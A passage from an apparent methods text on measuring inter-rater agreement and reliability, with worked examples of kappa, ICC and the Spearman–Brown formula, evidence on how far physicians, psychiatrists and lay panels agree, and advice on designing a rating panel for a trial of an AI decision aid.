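For categories, two ratings either match or don't, and alpha is almost the same as kappa (0.34 for Anna and Martin's lopsided set). For scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. The two judges from earlier who scored four decisions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 3, 4, 6, 7 are always one point apart, so the observed disagreement is 1. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores, whoever gave them, is about 6.3. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/6.3, or 0.84, although percent agreement is zero.

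Alpha works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel where each page goes to three judges out of twelve. It leaves out pages that only one judge has read. It can also handle lists of reasons if the researcher defines what counts as a difference between two lists. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that if a box both judges leave empty counts as a match, raw agreement rises with every irrelevant option on the form. For example, adding "fear of flying" to a list of reasons for resigning would raise the agreement between Anna and Martin even though neither ticked it. Jaccard overlap avoids this because it ignores boxes that neither judge ticked.

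The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores and measures reliability directly. It splits the variation in scores into three parts: differences between items, differences in how strict the judges are overall, and a remainder. The remainder mixes a judge's particular reactions to particular pages with plain inconsistency, and separating those takes further ratings. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, set out the resulting versions. For a single judge's score, the two main ones are:

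ICC for absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + judge variance + remainder)

ICC for consistency = item variance / (item variance + remainder)

For the two judges who are always one point apart, the item variance is 3.33, the judge variance is 0.5 and the remainder is zero. Consistency is a perfect 1, because the judges put the decisions in the same order with the same gaps. Absolute agreement is lower, at 3.33 / 3.83, or 0.87, because one judge is stricter.

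The choice between absolute agreement and consistency depends on how the researcher will use the scores. If a page needs a 5 or more to count as a good decision, the same page could pass with a lenient judge and fail with a strict one, so the researcher should report absolute agreement. If the researcher only wants to compare the aided group with the other group, and every judge reads every page, a judge's strictness affects both groups equally and consistency is enough. In most large trials, however, different judges read different pages. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that some participants then get stricter judges than others, so the consistency formula has to include part of the judge variance. If no judge reads more than one page, absolute agreement and consistency are identical.

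The mix of cases affects these measures too, because ratings that fall close together leave little variance between items. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people scored AI-written fact-checks from 0 to 10 on six criteria. Averaged over three AI models, their scores differed by only 0.84 points, yet alpha was 0.157. AC2, a version of AC1 for scales, was 0.764. The two people usually gave similar scores, but those scores would be a poor guide to which fact-check was better. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, warns that the usual ICCs may not apply when the things being rated are very similar.

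### One judge or the average of several

All the reliabilities so far concern one judge's scores. A panel usually averages its scores, and an average is more reliable because the judges' individual errors partly cancel out. Which reliability to report depends on whether the scores put to use will come from one judge or from an average of several. Ten Hove and colleagues discuss a study in which two raters scored the communication skills of each of 29 trainee clinicians. In practice only one rater would assess each trainee, so the relevant reliability was that of a single rater's scores. In another study, three researchers coded each child's drawing and the analysis used the average of their scores, so the relevant reliability was that of a three-person average.

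The gain from averaging follows from the ICC formula. Call one judge's reliability r. If we set the total variance of one judge's scores to 1, the item variance is r and the error variance is 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the item variance alone, because they all read the same pages. If their errors are independent, it divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

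R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the usual form,

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the number of judges needed to reach a chosen reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a target of 0.8, this simplifies to 4(1 − r)/r. If one judge's reliability is 0.37, the result is 6.8, so the panel needs 7 judges. The number needed rises steeply as reliability falls, to 11 judges at 0.27 and 25 at 0.14. Adding judges helps less when the panel is already reliable. Doubling the first panel from 7 judges to 14 would raise its reliability only from 0.80 to 0.89.

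If we treat the average correlation between two judges as the reliability of one judge, two earlier results show how widely the number of judges needed per item can vary. The experts who ranked management advice had an average correlation of 0.158, so a researcher would need about 22 of them. Levitt's raters, who judged how much each decision matters in a life, had an average correlation of 0.707, so two would be enough.

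The formula assumes that extra judges are as good as the existing ones and that all the judges' errors are independent. A study of intelligence reports makes it possible to check the formula's predictions against real panels, but a successful check would not rule out errors that all the judges share. If every judge is impressed by fluent writing, for example, fluent pages get high scores from everyone, and the formula treats this as a real difference between the items. If one judge's reliability is 0.37 but 0.10 of that comes from fluency, the average of seven judges will still have a reliability of 0.80. Only about 59% of the variation in the averages will reflect the quality of the decisions, and adding judges cannot raise this above 73%. An AI aid that polishes people's prose would score well with such a panel without improving any decisions. Judges who talk before they score can also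 come to share errors.

### The usual cut-offs

Three sets of cut-offs are commonly used to judge whether a value such as 0.33 or 0.76 is good. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports them as poor for zero or less, slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, writing in 1994 about clinical tests, called values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Krippendorff, who was concerned with research that draws conclusions from coded texts, asked for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allowed tentative conclusions down to 0.667.

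| Value | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Fair | Poor | Too low to use |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Good | Too low to use |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Excellent | Tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Excellent | Acceptable |

The cutoffs for acceptable agreement conflict because they were set for different purposes. Landis and Koch wanted words to describe a table of results, and they acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff wanted to stop people from drawing conclusions from bad data. None of the cutoffs is based on how much harm a given amount of disagreement does, and the same amount does more harm in a verdict on one person's decision than in a comparison of two groups.

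The labels also don't account for the mix of cases or for how many judges' ratings are averaged. Anna and Martin's agreement goes from "fair" to "substantial" when they rate a set of decisions split more evenly between good and bad. On Cicchetti's scale, the reliability of one judge's ratings is poor at an ICC of 0.37, but the reliability of the average rating from seven such judges is excellent.

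Applying the labels to AC1 is even worse. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) used Landis and Koch's labels for AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a much-cited study of personality-disorder diagnoses in 67 patients, and many others have followed. Vach and Gerke object that the labels were meant for kappa, which is usually lower, and Geijer and colleagues also call the practice inappropriate. Kim and colleagues use the labels for AC1 too, and so report "almost perfect" agreement among scientists who rarely agreed on which human criticisms were wrong. Labelled the same way, the judges in the first table who rated at random would have "substantial" agreement.

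### What to report

Ten Hove and colleagues note that the label for a single dataset can run from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so a researcher who tries several can simply publish the most flattering one. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting at least one other beside it. For a panel like the one in the job-and-parent trial, kappa or alpha would be a sensible main choice for categories and an ICC for scores. Any report of agreement should also include the following:

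- **Raw agreement.** For categories this is the percentage of matches, preferably for each verdict separately. For scores it is the average gap between two judges.
- **A confidence interval.** Anna and Martin's kappa of 0.33 comes from 100 decisions, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.62. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 items in each language. In one language all three agreed on 84% of the items, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 with an interval that included zero.
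- **The case mix.** Readers need the share of items in each category, or the average and spread of the scores. James cites a survey of 591 language datasets which found that many papers give a kappa without taking uneven categories into account.
- **The number of judges.** This means how many there were in total, how many rated each item, and how many items had more than one judge. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed AI answers, but the procedure gave priority to answers that nobody had reviewed yet. Few answers got a second opinion, so the study treats its own agreement figures as exploratory, including an AC1 of just 0.29 on whether an answer was fit to publish.
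- **The exact form of the coefficient.** "ICC = 0.80" could describe one very consistent judge or the average of 25 judges who barely agree. The report should state whether the figure is for one judge or an average, and whether it measures absolute agreement or consistency. For weighted kappa and alpha, it should state how differences between scores were counted.

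## How far practising experts agree

Physicians have judged each other's decisions for decades, and they also judge whether patients can make their own decisions. Both tasks provide a record of how often experienced professionals agree when nobody can look up the answer, though neither is the same as judging whether the payroll manager should resign.

### Reviewing a colleague's care

In peer review, a physician reads a patient's record and rates how well a colleague treated the patient. Like a member of the job-and-parent panel, the reviewer wasn't there and has to judge from a written account. But the reviewer has some advantages, because both physicians had similar training and wanted the patient to get better, and research has often settled which treatment works.

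A single reviewer's rating of overall quality usually has a reliability of only about 0.2 to 0.3. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis with an average weighted kappa of 0.31 and a systematic review with kappas from 0.32 to 0.70. Some of this variation may come from differences in what the reviewers rated and in their experience and training.

Reviewers also disagree about how bad a lapse has to be before it counts. In one comparison, nurses and physicians reviewed the same hospital charts, the nurses against explicit criteria and the physicians by their own judgment. Kappa for complications was 0.36 among surgical patients and 0.59 among medical patients, but only 0.00 and 0.13 for problems with the quality of care. When they disagreed, physicians said the problems were unavoidable, were small lapses in otherwise satisfactory care, or had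 done no harm. Similarly, two members of the trial's panel could both notice that the payroll manager never priced a paid carer, but only one might think it matters.

### Stronger evidence, higher reliability

Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, tested whether reviewers are more reliable when there is better medical evidence about what works. They developed a form for structured implicit review, in which reviewers decide for themselves what good care is, as in the study of frail older people. Twelve physicians used it for 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from 26 clinics and hospitals in the US veterans' health system. They rated a year of care, in and out of hospital.

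Each patient had one to four of the conditions studied. Hofer and colleagues classed the evidence base as highly developed for diabetes and high blood pressure, and as less developed for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease) and a collection of acute conditions.

The reliability of a single review was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, and between 0.16 and 0.26 for the other conditions. The researchers had predicted that it would be higher for diabetes and high blood pressure, according to an earlier report by Hofer, Asch and colleagues on a smaller set of reviews (in *Measuring Quality of Care*). By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging across 5 reviewers for these two conditions and 12 to 21 for the others.

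Hofer and colleagues concluded that the reviewers' noise and individual biases were no smaller for diabetes and high blood pressure than for the other conditions, but that the reviewers as a group saw larger differences between patients' care. If the errors were the same size for all conditions, the reliabilities imply that the variance between patients was roughly 2.4 to 4.5 times as large for these two. The breakdown of the variation in *Profiling quality of care* fits this conclusion a little less well, because it shows quite a lot of noise for acute conditions and relatively large differences between reviewers for both acute conditions and COPD.

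Part of the explanation is probably that evidence gives reviewers a common standard for telling good care from bad. But the care of diabetes and high blood pressure may also have varied more at these sites, and records for both conditions include numbers, such as blood sugar readings, that any reviewer can check. The study can't rule these explanations out, because it defines the true quality of a patient's care as the rating that the whole population of physician reviewers would give. If they had all learned a mistaken guideline, care that followed it would count as good.

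In the earlier report, removing differences in strictness between reviewers raised the reliability for diabetes and high blood pressure from 0.45 to at most 0.53. By the ICC formulas, this means that strictness accounted for up to about 15% of the variation. About another 40% came from reviewers who reacted differently to particular records or were inconsistent, and correcting for strictness would not reduce that part.

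The payroll manager's decision is more like the conditions with weaker evidence. Levitt's coin-toss study provides some evidence about people torn over quitting a job, but no body of trials shows whether a daughter with three years of savings does better by resigning. For a panel of professionals judging her decision as a whole, a reliability near 0.2 seems a safer guess than one near 0.46.

### Judging whether a patient can decide

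*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses an amputation. She says she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her physician, who has known her for 15 years, thinks she has become more confused over the past year and now seems depressed. Her refusal stands if she has the capacity to decide, which Appelbaum also calls competence; otherwise, someone else must decide for her.

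Legal standards for capacity vary, but they generally require that a patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her own situation, and reason about the options. The standards don't require the choice to be good, and Appelbaum notes that patients have a right to make "unreasonable" choices. A judgment of capacity is therefore close to the reasoning question on the trial's form, while the worth question is deliberately left out.

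A physician's view of whether the decision is good can still affect the verdict indirectly. In practice, Appelbaum writes, physicians apply a stricter test when the likely consequences of the decision are more serious. A physician who thinks that death from gangrene is a terrible outcome may therefore demand clearer reasoning from this patient than a colleague who finds her wish understandable. The task also differs from the panel's in that the verdict is yes or no, it concerns the person's ability more than the decision itself, and the law presumes that most adults pass.

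In each of three studies, the experts all judged capacity from the same recorded interviews. Marson and colleagues (1997) recruited five physicians from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology, all experienced in assessing people with dementia, who watched interviews about consent to treatment without knowing who had a diagnosis. In a larger study, five experienced psychiatrists watched interviews with people who had Alzheimer's disease and judged whether each person could consent to a hypothetical drug trial, consent to a hypothetical trial of brain surgery, or appoint somebody to make research decisions for them. *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments* (Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues, 2007) used a panel of experts who read transcripts of interviews with consecutive patients on general medical wards.

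| People judged | Judges | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease | Five physicians | Video | 0.14 |
| 16 healthy older people | The same five physicians | Video | 1.00 |
| 188 people with Alzheimer's disease (555 interviews) | Five psychiatrists | Video | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| 40 general medical inpatients | Panel of experts | Transcript | 0.76 |

### Why the three results differ

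The clearest explanation is the mix of cases, because Marson and colleagues' design isolates it. The same physicians, watching the same kind of interview, agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people and 56% of the time about the people with mild Alzheimer's disease. (The kappa of 1.00 for the healthy group is hard to square with 98% agreement. One dissent among the 80 verdicts would produce about 98% agreement between pairs and a Fleiss' kappa of roughly zero, so the percentages are the better comparison.)

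The physicians agreed 56% of the time, and a kappa of 0.14 implies that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. This suggests that their verdicts split almost evenly between competent and incompetent, so the kappa paradox doesn't explain the low kappa. Their agreement was little better than chance because the patients were hard to judge, as people with mild dementia are often close to the borderline of competence.

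Adding clear cases would have made the measured agreement among Marson's physicians much higher. If we pool all 45 people and assume an even split of verdicts on the patients, the same verdicts give overall agreement of about 71% and a kappa of about 0.34. Raymont and colleagues' patients were also a mix of clear and disputed cases. Those whom everyone judged capable had better cognition than those whom everyone judged incapable, and the disputed patients fell in between. Their figure of 0.76 is a fair estimate for a typical mix of ward patients, but it doesn't show that the panel would have agreed more than Marson's physicians did on mild Alzheimer's disease.

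Raymont and colleagues' judges may also have had less to disagree about because they worked from transcripts, which leave out the patient's face, voice and hesitations. But the studies differed in their patients as well as their material, so comparing them can't show how much the transcripts increased agreement.

Letting each judge collect their own material adds another source of disagreement. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five specialists rated outpatients with schizophrenia from 0 to 100 on four abilities needed for consent. Each specialist held a separate, unstructured interview based on a scenario from their own field. Correlations between pairs of specialists ran from −0.01 to 0.65. The judge, scenario and conversation all varied together, so it is impossible to tell which caused the low correlations.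 Agreement can still be high when interviews are separate. When two interviewers saw 55 psychiatric patients one to seven days apart, using the same structured interview, kappa for their verdicts was 0.82.

A clear legal standard seems to improve agreement. Appelbaum reports that in the research that began with Marson's five physicians, giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa from 0.14 to 0.46. Apart from case mix, no other explanation has such direct evidence. The psychiatrists who judged research consent had less to guide them because assessing capacity for research was relatively new to them, and the researchers list this among the likely reasons the psychiatrists disagreed.

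In that study, agreement also varied widely depending on which two psychiatrists were compared, with kappa ranging from 0.17 to 0.64. All five watched the same videos, so differences in the patients or the material cannot explain the range. The researchers found that some psychiatrists were stricter than others, and that psychiatrists were only moderately consistent when they judged the same case again.

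A difference in strictness alone can produce a low kappa. Suppose two psychiatrists would rank 100 patients in the same order of ability, but one finds 80 of them capable and the other only 40. They agree about the top 40 and the bottom 20, or 60% of the patients. Chance agreement is 44% (0.8 × 0.4 plus 0.2 × 0.6), so kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.29. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the two had quite different ideas of what capacity is. Asking them for a score as well as a verdict would reveal that they differ only in how much ability they require.

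### Work and money

Newer research covers decisions that are closer to the payroll manager's, but still not the same. In Switzerland, a person's disability benefit depends largely on an expert's estimate of how much they can still work, from 100% to 0%. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 280 ratings of 55 claimants by 40 psychiatrists, all trained in a structured method. For each claimant, one psychiatrist did the interview and three others watched it on video. The reliability of the ratings was 0.44 for the claimant's last job and 0.45 for suitable alternative work.

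These figures are about as high as those for diabetes care, but the differences between experts are still very large. For alternative work, the standard error of one psychiatrist's estimate was about 21 percentage points. Kunz and colleagues calculate that the error must be below 9 points if two psychiatrists are to rarely differ by more than 25. By the same formula, an error of 21 points means that about one pair in twenty will differ by 60 points or more. A difference that large could separate a claimant who can work most of the week from one who can hardly work at all.

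Kunz and colleagues suspected that psychiatrists might agree more about mental functions, such as attention and emotional stability, than about the abilities needed in alternative work, because they are experts in mental health and not in work. But the psychiatrists' ratings were hardly any closer for mental functions, with a standard error of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.49 for work abilities. Reliability was higher for mental functions, at 0.46 compared with 0.26, because the claimants differed more in them, much as Hofer and colleagues' patients differed more in their diabetes care.

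Studies of financial advice describe how recommendations vary but do not report a kappa or a reliability coefficient. In a survey reported in American Portfolios' *Variations in Advisor Portfolio Recommendations*, 129 advisers read ten short profiles of imaginary millionaires and recommended one of seven portfolios for each. The recommendations mostly followed finance theory, but advisers with different characteristics recommended materially different portfolios for the same client. One possible reason is that, in some areas, planners were more likely to recommend products that they or their spouses owned, or that they were licensed to sell, as *The Quality of Financial Advice* found in an experiment with Canadian financial planners.

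The most dramatic examples come from Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company with a commercial interest in showing that advisers need better tools. According to interactive investor's *Financial advisers’ risk decisions ‘closer to totally random’*, one adviser in its study rated an imaginary client very low risk and another rated the same client very high risk. For a different client, advisers split evenly between low, medium and high. These may be the worst cases in the study, so they are weak evidence of how often advisers disagree. But the advisers were judging fit, that is, how much risk suits the client, and they all worked from the same description.

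### What credentials buy

None of these studies had senior and junior experts judge the same items, so how much seniority adds to agreement is unknown. Seniority clearly doesn't guarantee agreement, and neither does a relevant specialty. Marson's physicians all had experience of assessing people with dementia, but Marson and colleagues concluded that physicians' judgment was not a gold standard for capacity in these patients. In Di Fazio and colleagues' study, the forensic psychiatrist and the medico-legal doctor were the specialists whose work is closest to the law, but their ratings had the lowest correlation of any pair on three of the four abilities.

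Experts seem to agree most on clear cases and on questions their field has settled. Two pension advisers should calculate about the same figure for the payroll manager's lost contributions. But their expertise doesn't help them judge how large an omission makes a decision poor, or whether time with her father is worth the money. On those questions, an adviser's score probably reflects personal strictness and values as much as a layperson's would, and people may trust it more than they should.

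For the job-and-parent trial, this is a reason to ask each profession only about the parts of the decision that its training covers. The researcher should also have at least two members of each profession read the same sample of pages. If only one social worker and one financial adviser read them, a difference in their scores could come from their professions or from the two individuals. The researcher could also use the sample to work out how many experts each page needs.

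## When a lay panel can stand in for experts

If one professional's rating of the payroll manager's decision has a reliability near 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula calls for 16 professionals per page, or 3,200 readings for the 200 pages in the job-and-parent trial. Few researchers could pay for that. Lay judges are cheaper and much easier to find, so a researcher will want to know whether they would do as well. That could mean any of three comparisons:

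- Lay judges with one another. Do two people recruited online give the payroll manager's page the same score?
- The lay average with the expert average. Do the pages that 30 lay judges rate highly also get high scores from social workers and financial advisers?
- Either group with a right answer. This requires a question whose answer someone can look up.

A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Most lay judges would agree that Reno is east of Los Angeles, but it is west. The lay average can also track the expert average closely even if individual lay judges hardly agree with each other, because averaging removes much of their individual noise.

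### Arguments with a known answer

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, compared both groups' judgments with the correct answers. Teams of volunteers had 48 hours to solve a set of problems and explain their solutions. The 17 problems in the analysis included exam questions in logic, a probability puzzle and photographs to locate on a map. Raters then saw two teams' explanations of the same problem side by side and chose the one they thought was better justified. They didn't know how accurate either answer was.

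Three novices and two experts judged each pair of arguments. The novices were 218 online workers. The experts were five postdoctoral researchers and one doctoral student with a background in logic or the psychology of reasoning, and all six had graded logic coursework.

Pairs of novices chose the same argument 70.6% of the time, and pairs of experts 81.0%. Since guessing would give 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.41 and 0.62. Novices picked the argument for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and experts 74.4%. The experts judged only nine of the problems, chosen to suit their expertise, so these figures overstate the gap a little. On those nine problems alone, Marcoci and colleagues found accuracy of 66% for novices and 76% for experts.

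In both groups, raters agreed with each other more often than they were right. Two novices who were each right 62.2% of the time and made their mistakes independently would have agreed on only 53% of pairs. Their actual agreement implies that both chose the argument for the worse answer on about 23% of pairs, compared with 14% if their mistakes had been independent. For experts, the figures are about 16% and 7%. (The accuracy figures leave out pairs with equally accurate answers, so these estimates assume that raters agreed about as often on those pairs as on the rest.) Some arguments evidently misled most of the people who read them, and a researcher who saw only the agreement figures would have overestimated how often the raters were right.

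Not all of these choices were errors of judgment. The raters had to say which argument was better justified, and a team can reason well but make a mistake at the last step, or guess correctly and explain it badly. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect check on ratings of reasoning, but even that check is unavailable for the payroll manager's page.

The gap between experts and novices looks smaller when many choices are combined. Marcoci and colleagues calculated how often each argument won its comparisons. This win rate correlated with the accuracy of the answer at 0.41 when experts chose and 0.34 when novices chose. The argument's length in words correlated with accuracy at 0.27, so the novices' lead over word count was about the same size as the experts' lead over the novices.

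### Matching the expert average

When there is no right answer, the usual test of a lay panel is whether its average rating matches that of experts. A high correlation between the two averages isn't enough to show a match, because lay judges could rank the items as the experts do but rate them more leniently, and so put more of them above a cut-off.

In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) asked ten published writers and 106 college students to rate the creativity of 203 short stories, each written by another student in ten minutes. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.71. In an earlier study of poems, with the same numbers of experts and novices, the correlation was only 0.22.

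The writers' average ratings had a reliability of 0.92 and the students' 0.93, but there were ten times as many students. Kaufman and colleagues estimated that ten students would have reached only 0.53. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one writer's ratings had a reliability of about 0.55 and one student's about 0.10, so a reliability of 0.80 would require 4 writers or 35 students.

The students and the writers differed in what they found creative, and recruiting more students would not have made their averages match. Both averages were already nearly free of noise, and correcting for what remained raises the correlation between them only from 0.71 to about 0.77. Kaufman and colleagues cite a minimum of about 0.90 for replacing experts when individual scores matter, with somewhat lower values acceptable for comparing groups.

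Their standard favours the experts, however, because their method treats the combined opinion of experts as the best available measure of creativity. Students who disagree with writers are therefore wrong by definition. Kaufman and colleagues allow that lay ratings might be a good measure of something else, such as whether a work will sell. Giving writers the last word on creative writing is at least defensible, but no profession has similar authority over whether the payroll manager should want to wash her father herself.

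Kaufman and colleagues also suggest that students came closer to the experts on stories than on poems because more people read fiction than poetry. If that is right, experience may matter more than credentials, and someone who has looked after a parent could be a better judge of her page than someone who hasn't, whatever their jobs.

### When averaging works

Averaging cancels the mistakes that lay judges make independently but not the ones they share. If judges choosing between two options err independently and each is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p² × (3 − 2p). At the novices' 62.2%, this gives 68%, and a majority of 25 would be right 89% of the time. But if each judge is right only 36% of the time, a majority of three is right 30% of the time and a majority of 25 only 7%. A larger panel more reliably picks the answer that most lay judges favor,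 so it helps only if that answer is right.

*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the ratings from the reasoning experiment, shows how often the majority of the three novices chose the argument behind the more accurate answer. Overall, the majority did so 68% of the time, as the formula predicts, but the benefit varied greatly between problems. The table compares these majorities with the individual figures from the later report. The two reports scored accuracy slightly differently, so differences of a few points mean little.

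| Problem | One novice | Majority of three novices | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Critique of an argument, first problem | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 77% | 83% | 92% |
| Identifying an object | 65% | 64% | 90% |
| Simple probability | 52% | 55% | 44% |
| Critique of an argument, second problem | 36% | 36% | Not judged |

On the first critique problem, three novices together did about as well as one expert. On the object problem, combining the novices' votes didn't help, and the experts did far better. Most of the novices seem to have missed whatever the experts noticed, and on the same pairs, which would explain why voting didn't correct their mistakes.

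The probability problem misled the experts as well. It describes two groups of 100 people, in which 20% of Group A and 60% of Group B have a flying licence, and asks how likely it is that a person without a licence comes from Group A. Group A has 80 people without a licence and Group B has 40, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team explained this in a few lines. Another set out Bayes' theorem in full notation but calculated the probability for a person with a licence, and got 25%. A hurried reader could easily prefer the second explanation. Only 7% of the answers to this problem were correct, so there were few good arguments to find, but the experts still picked the more accurate side less often than they would have by chance.

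Lay judges can also share a tendency to rate generously. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts and a varying number of online workers answered the same 21 questions about the replies. The median weighted kappa across these questions was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the workers and the experts. The workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

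In one conversation, a person was told that we all wish things were different. The experts considered this reply dismissive because it treated her trouble as something everyone has. One of four online workers agreed, but the others thought the reply validated her emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay judges give people credit for meaning well. They also found that even after averaging, the crowd's scores agreed less with the experts' than the experts' scores did with one another. This is a weak test of averaging, because one of the four sets of conversations had only one worker per conversation and another had a median of three.

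The crowd did better than the experts on some comparisons, though. For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for help also reported how the reply made them feel, such as whether they felt understood. On six of these, the crowd's ratings were closer to their reports than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd and the people seeking support may simply both have scored too high, which would raise the kappa between them because weighted kappa is lower when raters score at different levels. Still, raters had to predict another person's feelings on these questions, and that person's own report seems a better standard for this than an expert's opinion, though it would be a poor standard for whether the advice was sound.

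### Personal and moral advice

Several recent studies had lay people and professionals judge the same advice, a task closer to the trial's than judging stories or logic problems. Most were designed to compare AI with human advisers, so they report which adviser each group preferred rather than how often the groups agreed on particular items.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In a pilot study, participants read the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's published advice beside advice from GPT-4, without knowing which was which, and chose the more useful. Lay people chose the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%.

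These similar percentages are very little evidence of agreement, because lay people and experts could have preferred the AI on nearly all the same dilemmas or on largely different ones. If each group has one vote per dilemma, totals of 59.6% and 55.5% are compatible with anything from 15% to 96% agreement. The expert figure is also very uncertain, because only 11 experts made these choices. Its confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the experts may have liked the AI's advice much less or much more than the lay people did.

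Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, found a clearer difference. In their study, 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals compared pairs of answers to young people's mental health questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a health professional. The young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and liked how clear and actionable they were. The professionals had no strong preference and often found ChatGPT's answers too detailed or lacking in empathy. But the professionals all worked for the service that had published the human answers, so they were comparing ChatGPT's answers with their colleagues' answers, which were perhaps written in their own house style.

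The criterion may matter more than who the judges are. Skjuve and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of ChatGPT with sleep specialists, in which lay people and professionals both rated ChatGPT as more empathetic. But lay people found ChatGPT's answers more helpful, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. Judging whether sleep advice will help requires knowing something about sleep. Experts don't have the same advantage in judging tone. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts who rated AI health counselling agreed moderately on whether it was correct but diverged on tone.

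It is hard to say who the experts are on everyday problems. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors to compare AI advice on self-discipline with top-voted replies from a Reddit forum. They call these raters experts but acknowledge that the term may not technically apply. The raters ranked the AI's advice higher than the Reddit replies. This doesn't show that professionals and the crowd have different standards, because the Reddit users couldn't vote on the AI's advice.

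Even close agreement between lay people and professionals would not show that advice does any good. A review, *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, describes a study in which health professionals and lay raters both preferred messages written by GPT over ones written by people, but nobody measured whether the messages made anyone exercise. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people who had received advice rated the AI's as more convincing than a human adviser's (5.01 against 3.45), but neither changed what they did when money was at stake.

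### Choosing and recruiting a lay panel

A lay panel is most likely to be enough when the page contains everything the judges need. This is reasonably true when they judge whether the payroll manager's decision fits what matters to her, provided that she wrote down what matters before the study. Judging her reasoning and spotting factual mistakes both require some outside knowledge. A lay judge can see that she never considered a paid carer, but probably not that she has misunderstood her pension. Professionals could check the points that need outside knowledge on every page and leave the overall score to the lay panel. This would take the professionals far less time than rating everything.

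Whether a lay panel can stand in for experts also depends on what the ratings are for. A panel that is too generous to everyone can still be used to compare the aided group with the other group. But the comparison is unreliable if the panel rewards something the aid produces, such as fluent prose. The young people in the Norwegian study, for example, liked clear structure. Participants should therefore write their pages without the aid, although they may still repeat some phrasing they remember from it.

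Before relying on lay judges, the researcher should have both panels rate the same sample of pages, then check how many lay judges it takes to get a reliable average, how closely that average tracks the experts', and whether the two panels put the same pages on the same side of any cut-off. Forty pages would be too few, because a correlation of 0.71 would have a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.84, and the lay panel could be either a poor substitute or a fairly good one. With 100 pages, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80.

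None of this applies to whether her preference is worth having. That question has no experts for lay judges to replace, and the judges' average depends on whom the researcher recruits. If 70% of the panel think as Anna does and give the payroll manager a 6, while 30% think as Martin does and give her a 3, the average is 5.1. With the proportions reversed, it is 3.9, and both panels could have a thousand members and a very reliable average.

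So the researcher has to decide whose values the panel should represent, such as those of the general public or of the people likely to use the aid, and recruit to match. Convenience samples can differ greatly from both groups. The students who rated the stories were 21 on average, and about three-quarters were women. Few people of that age have had to choose between keeping a job and caring for a parent. For this trial, the panel should include people who have cared for a parent, people who decided not to, and older people who may soon need care themselves. It should also include people with a range of religious and cultural views about what children owe their parents.

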